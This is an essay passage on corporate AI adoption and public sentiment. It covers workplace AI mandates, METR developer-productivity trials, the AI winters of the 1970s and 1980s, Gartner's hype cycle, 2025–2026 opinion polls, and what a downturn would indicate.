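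Employees can easily obey an order to use AI without getting anything useful done. *Human Resources Director* reports that Amazon employees began gaming an internal leaderboard that ranked them by their use of AI. A tax adviser whose firm wanted her to use AI twenty times a day could ask it to rephrase twenty emails. The firm would then see high adoption in its records and might conclude that it needs fewer advisers.

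There is little independent research on the orders themselves. The most relevant evidence is on how staff react when their employer gives AI as a reason for layoffs. Ma and his colleagues analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. The comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and those about job security were the most critical. Employees also complained about poor training and doubted that AI made them more productive. Their opinion of AI dropped sharply when their company announced layoffs that it attributed to AI.

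Ma also found that companies whose employees felt better about AI were more productive, while managers' optimism about AI, measured in about 10,000 earnings calls, had no significant relationship with productivity. He concludes that cutting jobs in the name of AI defeats its own purpose. The evidence that opinion of AI drops after layoffs is fairly convincing, because it comes from comparing the same companies before and after. The evidence for the link with productivity is much less convincing, because a company in trouble may have both low productivity and unhappy staff. People who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs may also write angrily about everything.

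Still, his explanation is plausible, since employees whose leader says AI will replace them have little reason to help make it work, even when ordered to. The managers who became less willing to adopt AI after a video about job losses reacted in much the same way.

### Why starting early can be reasonable

A company that waits for proof before adopting AI may wait too long, because it can learn much of what it needs to know only by using the technology. Swanson argues in *How Is an IT Innovation Assimilated* that organisations absorb a new technology by experimenting with it in everyday use until it becomes routine and people take it for granted. A call centre, for example, can't learn from another firm's results which of its own customers' requests the software will get wrong.

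Companies that adopt AI early may also be able to use better models sooner. Suppose the call centre starts when AI can take 25% of its requests. It learns that the software handles refunds well and fraud badly, rewrites its procedures and trains a few agents to check the answers. When a better model can take 40%, the call centre can hand over the extra requests within weeks, while a competitor that waited still has to do all this preparation. When AI's abilities rise as fast as they did in 2026, a year's delay could be expensive.

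But this argument supports using AI early, not dismissing people early. The firm can run the software alongside all 100 agents and switch it off if it fails. It can't easily rehire an agent with ten years' experience who has found another job, and who is best able to spot the software's mistakes. Cutting staff before there is proof makes most sense for a company that can't afford the trial, for example because it is already losing customers to a cheaper competitor and would run out of money before the results came in.

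## When high expectations end in disappointment or hostility

A company that bought AI to replace half its staff will probably call a 15% saving in time a failure, while one that had hoped for 10% would be pleased. *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (Bhattacherjee, 2001) adapted a theory from consumer research to explain such reactions and tested it in a survey of online banking users.

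In the model, people intend to keep using software if they are satisfied with it and find it useful. Their satisfaction and how useful the software seems to them both depend partly on confirmation, meaning how the results compare with what they expected.

Suppose software saves the tax adviser 15% of her 40-hour week, or six hours. Her satisfaction might equal the hours she saves plus half the difference between that and what she expected:

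| She expected to save | She saves | Difference | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours (10%) | 6 hours | +2 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| 20 hours (50%) | 6 hours | −14 | 6 − 7 = −1 |

The weights are invented, but they show how she could cancel software that saves her six hours a week. The real effect may be more lopsided, because bad experiences affect satisfaction more than good ones do, according to *Expectation Confirmation Theory*, an overview of the research.

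A bigger promise also persuades more people to try the software. If a promise of 10% persuades 30 advisers to try it and 27 keep it, a promise of 50% that persuades 70 to try it will produce more lasting users only if at least 28 of them (40%) keep it. So exaggeration can still increase adoption, even if it disappoints most of the people who try the software.

Bhattacherjee measured people's intentions, which some of them may not have acted on. *Expectation Confirmation in Technology Use* surveyed 1,113 people at two points in time. A model that accounted for both the size and the direction of the gap between expectation and experience explained their answers well.

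### Programmers who were slower and didn't notice

The theory may not always hold for complex technologies such as AI, because people find it hard to judge how well they perform. People may rely on what they expected instead, and can then be satisfied with poor results.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe what looks like a case of high expectations ending in disappointment. They ran a trial for METR with 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers decided at random, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI.

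The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, yet afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had also predicted savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The trial was small, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% slower, and the setting was hard for AI. The programmers knew their code thoroughly, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used the main AI tool before. They mostly worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far out of date. The 19% slowdown is therefore no guide to AI at the end of 2026. The gap between the programmers' perceived and measured speed is still a good reason to distrust user satisfaction as evidence that AI saves time.

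METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. METR (2026) found that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new recruits 4% less, though neither result was clearly distinguishable from no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers were no longer willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. AI helps most on such tasks, so the trial probably understates the time saved. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have driven away some people who would otherwise have accepted working without AI.

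Programmers' own estimates are much larger, but METR still doubts them. In its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR (2026) examined seven people who claimed, on two or more questions, that AI had increased the value of their work at least tenfold. It could check the public output of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, gave lower estimates than any other group.

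METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates, from records of their work, that seven of METR's technical staff finished tasks 1.5 to 13 times as fast with an AI agent as without one. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit on the real gain, since people give AI the tasks it does quickly.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem of people choosing their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Nobody in this pilot worked without AI, but unless Opus 4.6 slowed people down, Fable 5 brings a large gain over working without AI on this kind of task.

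### The 1970s: funders who felt misled

AI has gone through two long periods of disappointment. The term "AI winter" dates from a 1984 meeting of AI researchers, where some who remembered the first period warned of another. They expected pessimism to spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped.

In the US, the first big disappointment was machine translation. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating Russian into English, and newspapers wrote about a bilingual machine. The computer had a vocabulary of 250 words and translated 49 sentences that the researchers had chosen. The government spent about $20 million on the technology, largely to read Soviet documents. In 1966 an official committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and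 the funding ended.

In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. Researchers had promised general methods for solving problems and robots with common sense, but had delivered programs that worked on small, artificial problems. In his 1973 report, Lighthill blamed this shortfall on the "combinatorial explosion". A program with ten choices at each step faces 100,000 possible sequences after five steps and 100 billion billion after twenty. He concluded that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". The British government then stopped supporting AI research at most universities. Disappointment was one cause, but the council had also asked for the review partly because of bitter quarrels in Edinburgh's AI department.

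The US military's research agency, DARPA, lost patience at about the same time. It had hoped for a system that would obey a pilot's spoken commands. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave it one that understood English only if the speaker used words in a particular order. DARPA felt duped by the researchers, and in 1974 it cancelled a contract worth $3 million a year. Two years later another Carnegie Mellon system, Harpy, came close to meeting the speech project's original goals.

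The roboticist Hans Moravec blamed his colleagues for DARPA's anger. He said that after falling short, they were afraid to promise less when they asked for more money, so they promised more, and their results were then judged against the larger promise. But open-ended AI projects would have lost funding even if researchers had kept their promises, because in 1969 Congress had passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required DARPA to fund only research with a direct military purpose.

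These episodes fit the theory of disappointed expectations fairly well, except that the disappointed people were officials rather than users. AI had almost no users, so a few officials could end most of its funding, but they didn't end interest in the subject. The historian Thomas Haigh, who argues that there was no first AI winter, found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978.

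### The 1980s: customers who found something cheaper

During the second boom, companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human specialists. One of the first, XCON, saved the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million in six years. By 1985, companies around the world were spending over $1 billion a year on AI.

Many of them ran their programs on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for the programming language that AI researchers used. In 1987 the market for these machines collapsed because ordinary workstations from companies like Sun had become good enough and cost less. An industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Expert systems lasted longer, but they couldn't learn, they made absurd mistakes on unusual cases, and every change in the business meant more rules to rewrite. Even XCON became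 too expensive to maintain.

Governments had also invested in AI. In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which was supposed to produce computers that could hold conversations, translate, interpret pictures and reason like people. It had met none of these goals when it ended in 1992. Like the makers of Lisp machines, the project had relied on specialized hardware while ordinary computers were improving fast.

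Fear of falling behind Japan helped persuade DARPA to fund AI again in 1983. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of its computing office, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. DARPA never got the self-driving land vehicle or the pilot's assistant it had hoped for. But a planning system called DART, which survived the cuts, saved so much money in the 1991 Gulf War that it was said to have repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI.

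The Fifth Generation project is the clearest example of results that fell short of a promise. The collapse of the Lisp machine market is a poor example, because the machines did what their makers had promised. Customers left because a cheaper product did the same work, and an AI laboratory could lose customers to a cheaper model in the same way.

### How often technologies follow a hype cycle

The research firm Gartner generalises this kind of history in its hype cycle, a curve it has published since 1995. A new technology attracts attention and rises to a "peak of inflated expectations". It then falls into a "trough of disillusionment" when early projects fail, and slowly climbs to a "plateau of productivity" as people learn what it is good for. Gartner's analysts place each technology on the curve by judgement, which makes the curve hard to test.

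The investor Michael Mullany looked through Gartner's yearly hype cycle charts of emerging technologies from 2000 to 2016. Of more than 200 technologies, only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, roughly followed the predicted curve. Dozens appeared in only one year's chart. Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's records for evidence of the cycle and found them inconsistent.

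In 2024 *The Economist*, using a different method, estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go through excitement, despondency and then wide use. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that slump never recover. The estimate depends heavily on which technologies are counted, but the full cycle was unusual in the other checks too. People remember the internet's crash and recovery more readily than the technologies that never recovered. A slump therefore doesn't mean that a recovery will follow.

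### The doubts of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Gartner moved generative AI into the "trough of disillusionment" on its Hype Cycle. It reported that organisations had spent an average of $1.9 million on generative AI projects in 2024, but fewer than 30% of the managers responsible for AI said their chief executives were happy with the return. That August, GPT-5 disappointed many people who had expected a much larger advance.

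The same month, newspapers reported a finding that 95% of organisations were getting zero return from generative AI. It came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Technology shares fell in the following days, and many commentators cited the report as one reason.

The 95% figure came from weak evidence. The team interviewed people from 52 organisations, collected 153 survey responses at industry conferences, and read public accounts of about 300 AI projects. It counted a project as a success only if managers or users reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a project that saved a modest amount of time, or whose savings nobody had measured, counted as a failure. NANDA, which develops technology for connecting AI agents, recommended agents that learn as the way to succeed.

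In the report's figures for specialised AI tools, 60% of organisations had looked into them, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95% had not run a pilot at all. Many news stories instead reported that 95% of pilot projects had failed. For general chatbots like ChatGPT, 50% of organisations had run a pilot and 40% had succeeded, which is four in five of those that ran one.

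No slump in use or revenue followed to support the doubters. The share of US workers using generative AI leveled off in late 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026, before growth slowed in the autumn. Existing customers must have been buying far more. This shows that the disappointment of 2025 didn't make customers leave, but it doesn't prove that they were getting a return. A company whose leaders expect to replace staff may keep paying for some time without one.

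### People who believe the promise and dislike it

Someone can also lose enthusiasm for AI without being disappointed by it. A better model may win back the tax adviser if she thinks the software can't prepare a return, but it will make her more hostile if she thinks it can and that her firm will dismiss her because of it. So hostility can grow while AI improves, which the hype cycle doesn't account for.

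Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys, all based on random samples. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in each. In the one by Ipsos, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and only 2% called it extremely good. The other four gave these results:

| Survey in 2026 | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
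| Quinnipiac, March | 55% expect more harm than good in daily life | 34% expect more good |
| Annenberg, June–July | 42% expect a negative effect on the US | 17% expect a positive effect |
| Gallup, May | Nearly 40% say more harm than good | 9% say more good |

Much of the difference between the rows comes from how the questions were worded. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose. An AP-NORC poll in late September instead asked about the speed of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% said it was too fast and 8% said too slow. Among Democrats, 76% said too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

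It is less clear whether hostility is still rising. Pew Research Center found that the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in 2026. Other surveys show attitudes worsening more recently. The share who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In the survey by Gallup and Bentley University, it rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Gallup found the sharpest change among young adults, after two years of improving attitudes.

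Both patterns can be real, because a person who has felt uneasy since 2023 may only recently have decided that AI does more harm than good. But on Pew's measure, the jump came in the year after ChatGPT's release. The best-known forecasts of mass replacement, such as Dario Amodei's 2025 warning about office jobs, came well after that, so they can't have caused it.

Job loss is still among the most common worries. Nearly eight in ten people told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to add any. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his own job. He could picture self-driving trucks driving on the motorway day and night.

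He believes the promise and dislikes it, and many other people must too. In Quinnipiac's March poll, about 70% expected AI to cut jobs and 55% expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives. If the two groups overlapped as little as possible, 25% of adults would still hold both views (70 + 55 − 100), and the true share is probably much higher.

Other reasons for hostility to AI have little to do with replacement. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of respondents were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said people worried much more about others using AI to do harm. In March, 65% opposed a data centre in their community. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* reports that 72% cited electricity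 costs and 64% water use. People could object on those grounds whether they think AI is useless or expect it to take over.

Only 21% of Americans trusted the results they got from AI, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. People who distrust AI can still fear losing their jobs to it, because an employer may replace them with software that works badly.

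Some people who worry about AI also expect it to do good. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans were hopeful about scientific advances and concerned about jobs, and that most wanted to slow AI's development without stopping it. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar mix.

So far the hostility hasn't stopped people from using AI. In the same March poll, 51% said they used it for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) also found that more people were using chatbots. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful about the future. Generation Z may be an exception. About 81% expect AI to reduce job opportunities, more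 than in any other age group, and they are the least likely to use it at work. But many are students or have jobs in which AI is of little use.

Hostility seems more likely to limit AI through politics than through lost customers. People who use a chatbot every day can still vote against a data centre. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Such measures could make AI slower to build or more expensive, even if demand kept growing.

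### How today differs from the winters

In 1973 one British council could end most of the country's AI research. Today no single official could do that by cancelling a contract, because the money comes mainly from private investors and from customers in many industries. Millions of people would also notice if their AI tools disappeared.

Paying customers weren't enough to prevent the second winter, though. A more important difference is that expert systems stopped improving while their upkeep became more expensive, whereas AI models are still improving fast and the cost of a given ability keeps falling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Lighthill, by contrast, could easily see what the programs of 1973 failed to do.

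There is now some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Depending on the method, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. Even the low end of the range is nothing like the stagnation before the earlier AI winters.

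Spending on AI is more vulnerable because so much of it comes from four companies: Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft. If two of them decided to spend less, chip makers, builders and laboratories would all lose orders at once.

The valuations may be weaker still, because investors value the leading laboratories partly on the chance that they will build AGI. Moravec described the same trap. A laboratory worth nearly a trillion dollars can't easily tell its investors to expect only a good tool for accountants. They could be disappointed even if its revenue doubled, just as the tax adviser can be disappointed by six free hours a week.

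### What a downturn would prove

A fall in share prices would be weak evidence of what AI can do. If investors halved their estimate of a laboratory's chance of building AGI first, the laboratory's value could fall by hundreds of billions of dollars, even though its models would work as well as before and its customers would still be paying. Similarly, internet traffic kept growing after the telecoms crash.

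Cuts in research funding are just as unreliable as a sign of whether a technology will work. Neural networks, which learn from examples, lost most of their support after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the limits of the simplest kind in 1969, and researchers struggled to get money for them until the mid-1980s. The approach eventually worked, and ChatGPT is a neural network.

Losing customers would be much more damaging. If companies that had used agents for a year cancelled them at renewal, even though prices were falling, that would be good evidence that the work wasn't worth what it cost. It would count against the replacement view in particular, because a firm that had replaced its staff with agents couldn't cancel them without hiring people again. But if the customers only moved to a cheaper supplier, as the owners of Lisp machines did, the laboratories would lose business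 while AI went on spreading.

A long stall in abilities would be the most serious sign, but only if it came before funding ran out. New models need enormous computing power, so a financial crash would slow progress whether or not the technology was near its limits.
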